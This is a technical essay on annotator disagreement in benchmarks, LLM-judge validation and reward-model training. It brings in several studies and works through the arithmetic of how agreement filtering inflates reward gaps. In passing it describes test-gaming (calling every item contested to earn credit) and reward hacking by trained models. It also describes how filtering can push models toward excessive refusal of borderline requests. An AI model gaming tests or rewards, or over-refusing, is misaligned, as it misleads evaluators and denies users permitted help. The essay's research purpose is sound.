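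Scoring against **a set of acceptable answers** avoids penalising a defensible minority view. But if annotators split 3–2 on an item with only two options, either answer gets full marks, so the item can't separate good models from bad ones. The rule is more useful with three or more options, where it still penalises answers that no annotator gave.

If a test gives credit for recognising disagreement, a model could easily exploit this by calling every question contested. The test therefore has to include items with clear answers, on which that response loses marks.

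Builders can also apply any of these rules separately to the 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 items and report a score for each level of agreement. This is a good default because a single score can hide differences between models. In the earlier pool of 1,000 items, separate scores would show that one model did better on the clear items and the other on the contested ones. For the contested items, scoring against the vote distribution suits a model that informs or advises people, while scoring against the majority label suits a system that has to take one action.

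### Predicting a split vote

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models predict annotators' votes on hate speech, emotions and chatbot replies. It uses two measures. The first is the average gap between p, the share of annotators who gave one answer, and q, the model's prediction of that share. The second is the correlation, across items, between p(1 − p) and q(1 − q), which are largest when votes are evenly split. The correlation measures how well a model identifies the items that divide people, but it doesn't distinguish a 60–40 split from a 40–60 split, since both give 0.24. A model could therefore get the direction of every split wrong and still have a perfect correlation.

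How researchers ask for the prediction makes a large difference. Ni and colleagues compared asking the model directly for the percentage with asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. On high-disagreement items, the direct question gave closer predictions in 98% of comparisons. This is unsurprising because a model that predicts a 60–40 split should give the majority label all ten times, so the count would show 100% agreement.

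Ni and colleagues also compared reasoning models, which were trained on problems with checkable answers, with models trained on human preferences. The reasoning models predicted vote shares more closely in 62% of comparisons on a random sample of items, but in only 18% on items where at least two annotators had dissented and the minority was at least a third of the panel. Reasoning for longer did not help them, whereas the models trained on human preferences usually improved when asked to reason step by step. Training on single-answer problems may teach a model to settle on one answer. However, the experiment covers only one family of reasoning models, the DeepSeek-R1 series, and later models may behave differently.

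### Forced choice and response sets

The 3–2 vote doesn't record every answer each annotator considered reasonable, which matters for the acceptable-answers rule. Some of the three annotators who said "wrong" may have thought "not wrong" was reasonable too, but the form allowed only one answer, a format called forced choice. The alternative is to ask each annotator for a response set, meaning every answer they consider reasonable.

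Suppose 60% of people choose "wrong" and 40% choose "not wrong", but 30% of those who choose "wrong" would also accept "not wrong". Then 58% of people (40% + 0.3 × 60%) find "not wrong" reasonable, so most people accept the answer that lost the vote. If nobody would accept both answers, the figure stays at 40%, even though the recorded votes are the same.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can lead developers to choose the wrong LLM judge. Developers usually validate a judge by how often it matches people's forced choices. For example, a set of 100 chatbot replies might include 30 that are clearly toxic, 50 that are clearly harmless and 20 that could reasonably be called either. When forced to choose, people might call those 20 "not toxic".

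| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| View of the 20 ambiguous replies | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both answers are reasonable |
| Forced choice on those replies | "Not toxic" | "Toxic" |
| Match with people's forced choices | 100% | 80% |
| Match with people's response sets | 80% | 100% |

A company that wants to block every reply people could reasonably call toxic needs to block 50 replies. Judge Y's response sets identify all 50 and Judge X's identify only 30, but the usual validation would still select Judge X.

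Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks and found that validation by forced choice, the usual method, selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), reported 34%, based on five models judging toxicity in one dataset. Both figures are worst cases, and forced choice selected the best judge on some tasks.

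In a later draft with eight models, Guerdan and colleagues explain that they had only forced-choice votes from people for the 11 tasks, so they tried a range of assumptions about how often someone who chose the negative answer would also accept the positive one. They could measure this rate for the models, and it ranged from 10% to 53% on a task about whether summaries were fluent. If people vary as much as models do, the usual validation is unreliable. If people rarely accept a second answer, some forced-choice measures do nearly as well, particularly those that compare full vote distributions. They also assumed that the rate is the same for every item in a task, which is unlikely when some items are clear and others contested.

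Builders can avoid much of the problem by adding a "maybe" option and telling annotators exactly when to use it. For data they have already collected, they can ask annotators for both a single choice and a response set on a small sample, then use the sample to estimate the missing response sets. In the experiments, 100 such items worked almost as well as knowing the true rate. A response set takes annotators more effort than a single choice, so using a sample also saves work.

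### Do LLM judges beat people on contested items?

Some studies find that LLM judges match the majority on disputed items better than people match one another. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, tested this claim on three software-engineering benchmarks. People had rated code summaries, code readability, and commit messages (the notes programmers attach to each change). Two of the criteria were how well a commit message described the change and how well it explained the reason for it.

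| Benchmark | Items | Raters per item | What counts as low agreement | Share of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries | 1,163 | 3 | All three ratings differ | 3–12% |
| Commit messages | 400 | 6 | Ratings span two points or more | 45–50% |
| Code readability | 124 | 9 | Fewer than a third match the median | 7% |

The different definitions of low agreement explain part of the spread. One unusual rating out of six puts a commit message in the low-agreement group, whereas a code summary needs three different ratings. Some of the low-agreement commit messages may therefore reflect one person's mistake and not be contested in the sense used here. Still, all six people gave the same rating to only 8.5% of commit messages for "what" and 21% for "why", so a unanimity rule would have removed most of the benchmark.

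#### The held-out human

Evaluations usually compare a model judge with the median of all the human ratings, but compare people with one another. The two agreement figures are not directly comparable, because a median smooths out individual quirks and is easier to match. On low-agreement "why" ratings, GPT-4 had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 with the median, while the six people had an alpha of 0.40 with one another.

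He and colleagues gave people the same advantage by comparing each person's ratings with the median of the other five raters. The human figure rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead of 0.06 was not statistically significant.

#### Why a lead can remain

Holding out a rater doesn't remove the selection effect, because the same votes still determine which items count as contested. The effect is strong on the dinner-guest item, where three people said "wrong" and two said "not wrong." Each of the three is compared with a 2–2 tie among the other four raters, and each of the two with a 3–1 majority for "wrong." If a tie counts as half a match, people match the rest of their panel 30% of the time, while a judge that flips a coin matches the full panel's majority 50% of the time.

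The coin appears to beat people only because the item was chosen for their disagreement. A new person from a population that splits 60–40 would match the panel's majority 52% of the time on such items, so a judge should have to beat 52%. The gap between 30% and 52% comes from regression to the mean, which affects any votes used for selection.

#### The split-panel control

With six raters, one group can select the items and another can set the baseline. He and colleagues used three people's ratings to sort the commit messages by agreement. They then compared each rater in the second group with the median of the other two in that group, and GPT-4 with the median of all three. They repeated this for all 20 ways of choosing the first group and averaged the results.

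| Method, on low-agreement "why" ratings | GPT-4's lead over people |
|---|---|
| Usual comparison | 0.24 |
| Held-out human | 0.06 |
| Split panel | 0.03 |
| Five raters select the messages and set the label for both GPT-4 and the sixth rater | −0.04 |
| GPT-4 treated as one more rater | 0.07 |

The fourth row also removes a small mismatch in the held-out comparison, where GPT-4 is compared with a median of six ratings and each person with a median of five. The row's 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.03, which is consistent with no difference. The last row compares individual ratings without a median and shows a small, statistically significant lead. But it uses the same ratings to select the messages and to measure human agreement, so selection could account for the lead.

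On low-agreement "what" ratings, GPT-4 had no lead to explain. Its alpha was 0.15, compared with 0.34 for the held-out human.

#### The human-only control

Three raters are too few to split into two useful groups, so the code summaries needed another check. GPT-4-turbo's most impressive result was on the low-agreement summaries. When it rated how well a summary covered the code's content, its alpha with the median was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python. The held-out humans scored about zero, 0.43 below GPT-4-turbo in both languages.

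He and colleagues then held out one human rater, used disagreement between the other two to select the summaries, and scored the held-out rater as if that person were the model judge. The held-out rater led the other two by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. On the same summaries, against the same two raters, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30. Because all three raters came from the same pool, the held-out rater's lead can't be evidence of superior judgment, and neither can GPT-4-turbo's smaller lead.

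#### Results for all items and newer models

Over all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the held-out human on every criterion. GPT-4 came closest, scoring 0.75 on "why" against the human's 0.78. The usual comparison, with agreement among individual people, would have put GPT-4 ahead, at 0.75 against 0.69. It would also have put Mistral Large ahead on readability, at 0.28 against 0.23, but the held-out human scored 0.40. The difference between Mistral Large and the held-out human was not statistically significant, with only 124 pieces of code.

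He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, along with two systems, CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, that combine several judgments from the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

| Judge | "What", all messages | "Why", all messages | "Why", low agreement | Readability, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out human | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Best judge in the original study | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
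| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| CodeVisionary | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| SE-Jury | 0.15 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.46 |

The newer models beat GPT-4 on "what" but not on "why", and no judge improved on the originals throughout. The newer models used prompts that the original studies had found best for older models, which may have lowered their scores. CodeVisionary's result on readability is the best evidence that a judge can outperform people. Its lead over the held-out human became significant when both were scored against labels set by the remaining eight raters.

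Some of the lowest scores need careful interpretation. On commit messages that all six people rated identically for "why", Claude Opus 4.8 had an alpha of −0.03. Ratings in that group were so unevenly distributed that a few mismatches could lower alpha to chance level, just as kappa falls when nearly every reply is safe.

These benchmarks concern code, so the effects may differ in size for moral or safety judgments. The coin-flip arithmetic still applies, because it depends only on the votes. Anyone who reports that a judge beats people on contested moral questions should therefore show that a held-out person would not do the same.

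### A summary score that drops contested items

To rank many judges, He and colleagues propose a single score called Human-Ceiling Agreement. For each item, let C be the average distance between two people's ratings, D the average distance between the judge's rating and a person's, and R the same distance for a scorer who draws ratings at random according to how common each one is. The item's weight is w = R − C, or zero if that is negative, and

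HCA = Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C)

A judge no better than random scoring gets 0, and one as close to people as they are to one another gets 1. He and colleagues work through three items on a five-point scale, with random scores spread evenly:

| Human ratings | C | R | Weight | Judge's rating | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
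| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | Any | No effect |

The judge's score is (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1)/(2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67), or 0.60. The judge's answer to the third item doesn't affect the score.

The weighting makes sense for comparing judges, since a disputed item gives little evidence about which judge is better. But it works much like an agreement threshold. With five annotators, two answers and equally common labels, a 5–0 item has a weight of 0.5, a 4–1 item 0.1 and a 3–2 item 0. Low-agreement commit messages make up 50% of the "why" ratings but only 17% of the weight, and 45% of the "what" ratings but only 8% of the weight. Publishing only this score would therefore remove most of the contested items' influence, even if the builder had kept them all in the dataset. He and colleagues recommend publishing the score beside separate results for each level of agreement, and keeping human review for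 the contested items.

### Benchmarks built from dilemmas

Some dataset builders write dilemmas on purpose instead of keeping the items that happen to divide a panel. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this for the ambiguous half of the MoralChoice dataset in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*.

GPT-4 wrote 1,142 candidates for the clear scenarios. The team removed duplicates and incoherent text. Three annotators then judged whether each remaining scenario had one clearly better action, and the team dropped those they found ambiguous, leaving 687. The 455 removed scenarios (40%) include the duplicates and incoherent text as well as the ambiguous scenarios.

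The team built the ambiguous half of MoralChoice separately, not from the removed scenarios. They wrote 100 dilemmas by hand, had an older OpenAI model produce 2,000 more in the same style, and cut them to 680 by removing duplicates and incoherent ones. No panel voted on whether the dilemmas divided people, whereas votes determined which Reddit posts qualified for the ETHICS set of divisive posts. MoralChoice therefore contains many dilemmas that its builders expected to divide people, but lacks the scenarios that annotators unexpectedly found ambiguous.

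The ambiguous half has no votes, so there is no majority or distribution to compare a model with. Scherrer and colleagues measured how consistently each model chose. They asked each question in six forms (three wordings, each with both orders of the two actions) and collected ten answers to each form. They summarised the answers with entropy, which is 0 when a model always picks the same action and 1 when it splits evenly. An 80–20 split gives about 0.7.

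Most of the 28 models they tested in 2023 were uncertain on the ambiguous scenarios, but several of the largest had clear preferences. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also tended to prefer the same actions, with a correlation of at least 0.75 between every pair. The team suspected that training on human preferences had caused this. The survey can't show whether those preferences matched most people's, because it doesn't record what people would choose.

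In *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) took a similar approach to everyday life. GPT-4 wrote more than 50,000 dilemmas, including whether to eat a disliked dish that a friend has worked hard to prepare. The team listed the values behind each action, removed values that appeared in fewer than 100 dilemmas, and sampled 80 dilemmas from each of 17 topics, for a total of 1,360.

A model's choice counts for the values behind the chosen action and against the values behind the other. Choosing to eat the dish, for example, counts for care and against honesty. This method reveals differences between models without declaring either choice correct. GPT-4-turbo favoured truthfulness by 9.4%, while Mixtral-8x7B neglected it by 9.7%. As with MoralChoice, the score describes a model's priorities but can't show whether they are appropriate. The score also depends on which values GPT-4 tended to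 write about, and the cut at 100 dilemmas removed the rarer values.

### When abstaining becomes the only right answer

AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 question sets, tests whether models decline to answer when they should. It includes MoralChoice and labels every ambiguous scenario as one on which the model should abstain. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited these labels in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* while testing a new training method.

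They looked for items on which four of their own models all contradicted the label. Of the 20 datasets, MoralChoice had the highest rate of such items, at 32.6% (445 of 1,367). If all 445 were ambiguous scenarios, the models contradicted the label on about two-thirds of MoralChoice's ambiguous scenarios.

Their main explanation is a contradiction in the test. The prompt tells the model to answer only A or B and forbids openings such as "I cannot", but AbstentionBench's label gives credit only for abstaining, so a model that follows the prompt fails the item. AbstentionBench inherited the instruction from Scherrer and colleagues, who had good reason to discourage refusals, since they wanted to learn which action each model preferred.

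Some of the labels are also doubtful. In one scenario, a friend wants help unloading a van full of stolen art. All four models refused to help, and the benchmark marked them wrong for not abstaining. Most people would probably refuse too, in which case the item isn't contested. A vote would have settled this, but MoralChoice collected none for its ambiguous half.

Agreement among four models doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Li and colleagues trained all four with the same method, so the models may share its biases. The researchers also had an interest in the result. Their preferred model's F1 score rose from about 69 to 78 in one test when they excluded MoralChoice and a set of medical questions with a similar rate of disputed labels. But every method they compared improved by 3 to 9 points, and they kept the full benchmark for their main results. The conflict between the prompt and the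 label doesn't depend on the models.

Even with a better prompt, the labels would treat every dilemma as having one correct response, "abstain" instead of A or B, so a model could still lose marks for a reasonable answer. In another MoralChoice scenario, a terminally ill mother asks her child to help her die. A model might advise against helping, explain why many people would disagree, and suggest talking to her doctors. This could count as a failure, depending on how the grader defines abstaining.

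A fairer test would let the model answer freely and separately record which action it recommended, whether it said that people disagree, and whether it declined to choose. Annotators could vote on the dilemma and on which kinds of response they find acceptable. The first vote would show whether the item is contested, and the second whether abstaining is a good response.

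## How filtering changes the trained reward model

Contested items cause the same difficulty in training as in testing. A reward model is trained to turn each panel's votes into a difference between two scores, and the size of that difference depends on how builders record split votes, or whether they discard them.

### From votes to score gaps

Reward models turn response A's lead over response B, z, into the predicted share of people who prefer A, P = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this formula in 1952, and rearranging it gives the gap that matches a true share p:

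z = ln(p/(1 − p))

An even split gives a gap of zero, compared with about 0.41 for 60–40 and 2.94 for 95–5.

Training moves the scores towards such a gap by reducing a loss. If t is the recorded label for A, the loss on one pair is

L = −[t × ln P + (1 − t) × ln(1 − P)]

The slope of the loss with respect to the gap z is P − t, so training widens the gap while P is below t and narrows it while P is above t.

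Suppose five annotators vote 3–2 for A. If the builders record a plain win, the target t is 1. The predicted probability P can never reach 1, so training on the pair keeps widening the gap between the two scores, however wide it already is. If they record the vote share, t is 0.6, and training on the pair stops widening the gap once it reaches 0.41. If they remove the pair, the reward model scores such responses using only what it learned from other pairs.

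A reward model also learns from groups of similar pairs. In thousands of pairs, for example, one reply might refuse a borderline request while the other complies, with 60% of people preferring the refusal in each pair. The table shows the gap a reward model would learn if it could recognise this kind of pair but not memorise individual ones.

| How the builders record the votes | Labels favouring refusal | Learned gap | Predicted share preferring refusal |
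|---|---|---|---|
| One random annotator per pair | 60% | 0.41 | 60% |
| Vote share of a panel of five | 60% on average | 0.41 | 60% |
| Majority of a panel of five | 68% | 0.77 | 68% |
| Plain win, kept if at least 4 of 5 agree | 79% | 1.35 | 79% |
| Plain win, kept if all 5 agree | 88% | 2.03 | 88% |

Single labels are noisy but unbiased, because the 40% that favour compliance reduce the learned reward gap between refusing and complying. The agreement filter removes more than half of these pairs, and a reward model trained on the rest learns that nearly four in five people prefer the refusal. A stricter agreement rule makes this overestimate larger.

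### An early result in favour of mixed agreement

In 2023, Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 summary pairs each from the dataset their 11–11 example came from. One set contained the pairs with the highest agreement, one contained the pairs with the lowest, one had a range of agreement like the full dataset's, and one was drawn at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 randomly drawn pairs. The set with a range of agreement like the full dataset's produced the most accurate reward model, and the lowest-agreement set produced the least accurate.

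They also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means the same order.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

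The range set did best on coherence and relevance, on which experts and non-experts often disagree, but the highest-agreement set did twice as well as the range set on factual consistency. The random set's correlation for factual consistency was 0.69 and the range set's was 0.35, although the two sets had nearly the same mix of agreement, so something other than agreement must also have a large effect. The study is stronger evidence against training only on disputed pairs than against training only on agreed ones.

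Gooding and Mansoor then used each reward model to train a small summariser. Before overfitting began, the summariser trained with the range set's reward model again produced the best summaries, judged by their overlap with reference summaries.

### Results in favour of clear pairs

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, sorted a public Anthropic dataset by the preferences of reward models instead of human votes. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders and averaged the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. About a quarter of the pairs had a negative average, so the models on average favoured the rejected response even after training on the opposite label.

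They divided the pairs into ten groups by this average and trained a new reward model on each group.

| Group, from lowest average gap | Result when trained alone |
|---|---|
| Bottom 20% | Worse than guessing |
| Next 20%, with gaps near zero | About 50% accuracy, the same as guessing |
| Remaining 60% | Clear improvement |
| Top 10%, within that 60% | Good, but not the best |

GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest gaps. Reversing the labels in the bottom groups made those pairs useful for training, and reversing discarded labels later did the same for Skywork-Reward-V2. Wrong labels therefore seem to cause most of the bottom group's harm, which supports filtering or correcting them.

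Pairs with a score gap near zero are harder to interpret. In the published example, a user asks for help with a running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. The two are nearly tied, and removing the pair does little harm. But a refusal that divides people evenly would also have a gap near zero, and the scores can't distinguish the two cases.

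With the top 10%, the problem was instead that training loss fell quickly to zero while validation loss rose. Wang and colleagues concluded that the reward model was learning superficial patterns. Replacing the win-or-lose labels with softer ones improved the results considerably.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, used equal-sized random samples as controls, which the earlier work lacked. They scored the same Anthropic data with an initial reward model, kept the 40% to 90% of pairs with the largest score gaps, and trained new reward models on those pairs. They then used the new reward models to train three language models, and GPT-4 compared their responses with the preferred ones in the dataset.

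| Language model | Win rate, all pairs | Best random sample | Best filtered sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

Filtered samples beat random samples at nearly every size, though picking the best of several sizes inflates the results for both. The gains generally shrank once the filter removed more than about half of the data. Lin and colleagues suggest that beyond that point the reward model learned too simple a preference.

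#### Confidence without accuracy

Filtering did not make the reward models more accurate on Lin's test pairs, but it raised their "calibrated accuracy", the average probability they gave to the recorded winner. This figure can rise without any new correct answers. Suppose a reward model picks the recorded winner in 70% of pairs, and the gap between its two scores is 1 in every pair. Its average probability for the recorded winner is 59%. If every gap grows to 3, the average rises to 68%, although the model makes the same choices. The experiment therefore shows that filtering made the reward models more confident, and the better win rates show that this can help in training.

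Lin and colleagues also argue for filtering mathematically. They compare the loss from a plain win with the loss from the true vote share and conclude that the average squared error falls as agreement rises. Their formula multiplies the average of (1 − p)² by the average of z², where p is the winner's vote share and z is the score gap. This treats the two as unrelated, but z depends on p. For a single pair with the correct gap, the squared error is (1 − p)² × z², which rises from zero for an even split to about 0.08 for 80–20, then falls to 0.02 for 95–5. A better argument uses the slope of the loss, since the slope determines how training changes the scores. At the correct gap, the slope from a plain win has size 1 − p, which is 0.5 for an even split and 0.05 for 95–5. This supports the claim that plain wins distort contested pairs most, but recording the vote shares would remove that distortion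 and keep the pairs in the data.

### Why the findings conflict

Researchers have defined "difficult" pairs in different ways. Wang's score is signed, so a mislabeled pair usually ranks at the bottom. Lin's score ignores the sign, so a clearly mislabeled pair can count as easy and stay in the data. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) calls a pair difficult if its validation loss is high. It concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Leaving out difficult pairs helped all four models tested, while sorting the remaining pairs from easy to hard made little difference. Difficult pairs did more harm in a dataset known to contain wrong labels, so labeling errors may explain part of the harm.

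*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) takes the opposite approach and keeps the 10% of the data with the smallest reward gaps, on the grounds that these pairs are the most informative. According to *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, a pair that benefits one model may harm another, so a filter tuned on one model may not suit another.

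Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, tried to isolate difficulty from these other factors. They treated the scores of one reward model, the oracle, as the truth, so they knew the true reward gap between any two responses. Training on easier pairs, those with larger gaps, consistently produced better models than training on harder ones, especially when the base model was small. The easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset with a fifth as much training. The advantage persisted when they added noise to the reward estimates.

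This helps to explain the earlier conflict. When researchers estimate difficulty with an imperfect model, their "hard" group mixes wrong labels with close calls, in proportions that vary by dataset. With an oracle, the hard group contains only close calls, and training on easier pairs still works better. But an oracle gives each response one true score, which rules out contested pairs in the sense used here, because two groups of people who rank the responses in opposite orders can't both match it. Wibisono and colleagues therefore give good evidence for dropping near ties, but their experiment does not cover moral disagreements.

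Even near ties may be useful for training. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) found that including some tied pairs in the training data improved reward models. *SoliReward* (2025), which studies reward models for generated video, gives a possible reason. Training only on pairs with a clear winner encourages the reward model to keep widening the gap between the two scores, and a video generator can then exploit features that receive extreme scores. Training on pairs of good videos labeled as ties keeps their scores close.

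### When the test has the same filter

A reward model trained on filtered pairs is often tested on similarly filtered pairs. This makes the test circular, because the training and test sets both lack the pairs on which filtering is most likely to do harm. Wang and colleagues, for instance, used a validation set that GPT-4 had cleaned.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested reward models only on pairs of personalised responses where a person had rated one "much better" than the other. It left out the "slightly better" pairs because people repeated those choices less often. When ten participants redid 75 comparisons three days later, they chose the same response again in 73.9% of the "much better" cases but only 58.6% of the "slightly better" ones. Unstable labels do make a test less reliable, but the "slightly better" group had only 29 repeated comparisons, and chance could easily produce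 a difference of this size. The resulting test can't show how a reward model handles weak preferences.

Accuracy is also too crude a measure, even on an unfiltered test, because it depends only on which response scores higher. A reward model that gives a 60–40 pair a score gap of 1.35 is as accurate as one that gives it the correct gap of 0.41. To detect the overstated gap, a test has to compare predicted vote shares with real ones. Zhang and colleagues, who catalogued the causes of disagreement in MultiPref, found that reward models score pairs that divide annotators much as if the annotators agreed.

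Gooding and Mansoor avoided the circular test by drawing their test pairs at random. Lin and colleagues did too, but each of their pairs had only one label, so the labels could not show where people disagreed. The most direct comparison is in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes Meta's work on social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three annotators judged which of two responses was more engaging, and the team trained reward models on three versions of the data. A pointwise reward model scores each response separately, while a pairwise one reads both together.

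| Training data | Pointwise, unfiltered test | Pointwise, unanimous test | Pairwise, unfiltered test | Pairwise, unanimous test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these pairs | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All three labels for every pair | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label for every pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

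Filtering the training data made almost no difference on the unanimous test, just as extra contested tweets neither helped nor hurt Leonardelli's classifier. Nie and colleagues conclude that unfiltered labels can train a good reward model but are too noisy to test one, since training barely changed scores on the unfiltered test. Their conclusion is reasonable, because even a reward model that always picked the majority's choice would match a random label on a 2–1 pair only two-thirds of the time.

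The same figures allow another explanation. Suppose half of the unfiltered test pairs were unanimous and made up the unanimous test. The pointwise model trained on unanimous pairs gained four points on them and nothing overall, so it would have lost about four points on the split pairs. The model trained on random labels would have lost about two on those pairs. But the model trained on all three labels would also have lost about four, which the filter can't explain. Nobody can rule out chance without the sizes of the training and test sets, though reporting the split pairs separately would have answered much of the question.

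### Keeping the vote shares

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares training on vote shares with training on majority labels, using four datasets that contain split votes. Majority labels gave wider score gaps, as the formula predicts, but their effect on accuracy was mixed. For a three-billion-parameter model, switching from vote shares to majority labels raised RewardBench accuracy from 71.7% to 75.9% with training data from MultiPref but lowered it from 79.4% to 77.7% with HelpSteer3.

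The effect on confidence was clearer. On another benchmark, reward models trained on PersonalLLM, a dataset in which models stand in for users, were about 59% accurate with either vote shares or majority labels. But their average loss was 0.73 with vote shares and 1.25 with majority labels. Always predicting 50% would give a loss of 0.69. The model trained on majority labels did much worse than that because it was overconfident.

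Fang and colleagues then used reward models trained on MultiPref to train a small language model, and judged its responses with a separate, larger reward model. Response quality soon fell with the majority-label reward model, which the team attributes to reward hacking, where a language model finds responses that score well without being better. Quality held up better with the vote-share reward model. The two reward models did about equally well when the team used them only to choose the best of several finished responses. The training result is the closest evidence that hiding disagreement harms later training, but it comes from one dataset and relies on a reward model's judgments.

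Vote shares still leave something out. Two nearly identical responses and two responses that split people into opposing camps both get a gap of zero. Fang and colleagues therefore predict both an average score, r, and a spread, s, for each response:

P = Φ((r_A − r_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Doubling every r and every s leaves all the predictions unchanged, so votes on pairs can't determine the scale. The team sets the scale by also labelling whether each response passes a low and a high quality bar. If 84% of judgments put a response above a bar at −1 and 50% put it above a bar at 0, then r is 0 and s is about 1. Adding these labels raised RewardBench accuracy to as much as 82.1% with MultiPref and 83.8% with HelpSteer3. But the labels came from a strong reward model or LLM judges, so some of the gain may come from what those models had already learned and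 not from the spread.

An experiment with human toxicity ratings found a larger benefit from keeping disagreement. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to use five-point scales to rate responses to prompts about gender. The researchers then used DPO to train seven language models on five versions of the toxicity ratings.

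| Ratings used | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| First rater only | 0.146 |
| Full consensus only | 0.039 |

The consensus result is weaker evidence against filtering than it appears, because the small training set could explain most of the difference. Raters gave different scores to about 85% of the 1,761 responses, so a full-consensus rule would leave roughly 260, compared with 5,475 individual ratings in the first row. Comparing the average with the first rater's score is fairer because each gives one rating per response. The average did much better, though part of its advantage may come from reducing noise. Ali and colleagues measured how toxic the trained models' responses were, but not how the models handled questions that divide people.

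### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would hold the training size fixed and use a test set that no filter has touched.

1. Collect 30,000 preference pairs from real requests, including many about conflicts of values, with five votes on each.
2. Build four training sets of 10,000 pairs. One contains only pairs with at least 4 of 5 votes on one side, recorded as plain wins. The other three use the same random draw from the whole pool, labelled by majority, by one random vote or by vote share.
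3. Train the same base model on each set with several random seeds. Choose the training settings on unfiltered validation pairs, since a filtered validation set would bring the filter back.
4. Draw another 3,000 pairs from the same sources and have 20 new annotators judge each. Use ten votes to sort the pairs by agreement and the other ten to score the reward models, so that selection doesn't distort the scores.
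5. At each level of agreement, report the accuracy and the difference between predicted and actual vote shares.

If 30% of the test pairs are contested, the test will have about 900 contested pairs. If two reward models disagree on a fifth of those, the margin of error on the difference in their accuracy would be about three points. The average vote share would have a margin of about one point, so the test would easily detect a reward model that predicts 79% where people split 60–40.

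Comparing training sets of equal size is unfair to unfiltered data because filtering uses more votes per pair. Collecting 10,000 pairs that pass a 4-of-5 filter takes about 12,300 candidates and 62,000 votes in the earlier pool, where 30% of items are contested. The same number of votes could label 62,000 unfiltered pairs once each. A fifth training set of that size would show which approach makes better use of a fixed number of votes.

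### From reward scores to deployed models

The experiments so far concern reward models and small language models. None of those described here tests whether filtering also makes deployed assistants overconfident about value conflicts, as many people suspect. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that combining divided votes determines which interpretations stay visible to the system that learns from them. This argument about the training process is plausible, but it is not a measurement of a deployed model.

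The mathematics of training is one reason to take this suspicion seriously. Developers commonly train a language model to maximize reward minus a penalty, weighted by η, for moving away from the original model. At the optimum, if one response earns z more reward than another, its odds relative to the other are e^(z/η) times what they were in the original model. Suppose the original model is equally likely to refuse the borderline request or comply with it, and 60% of people prefer the refusal.

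| Penalty weight η | Refusals with the correct gap (0.41) | Refusals with the gap from the 4-of-5 filter (1.35) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 99.9% |

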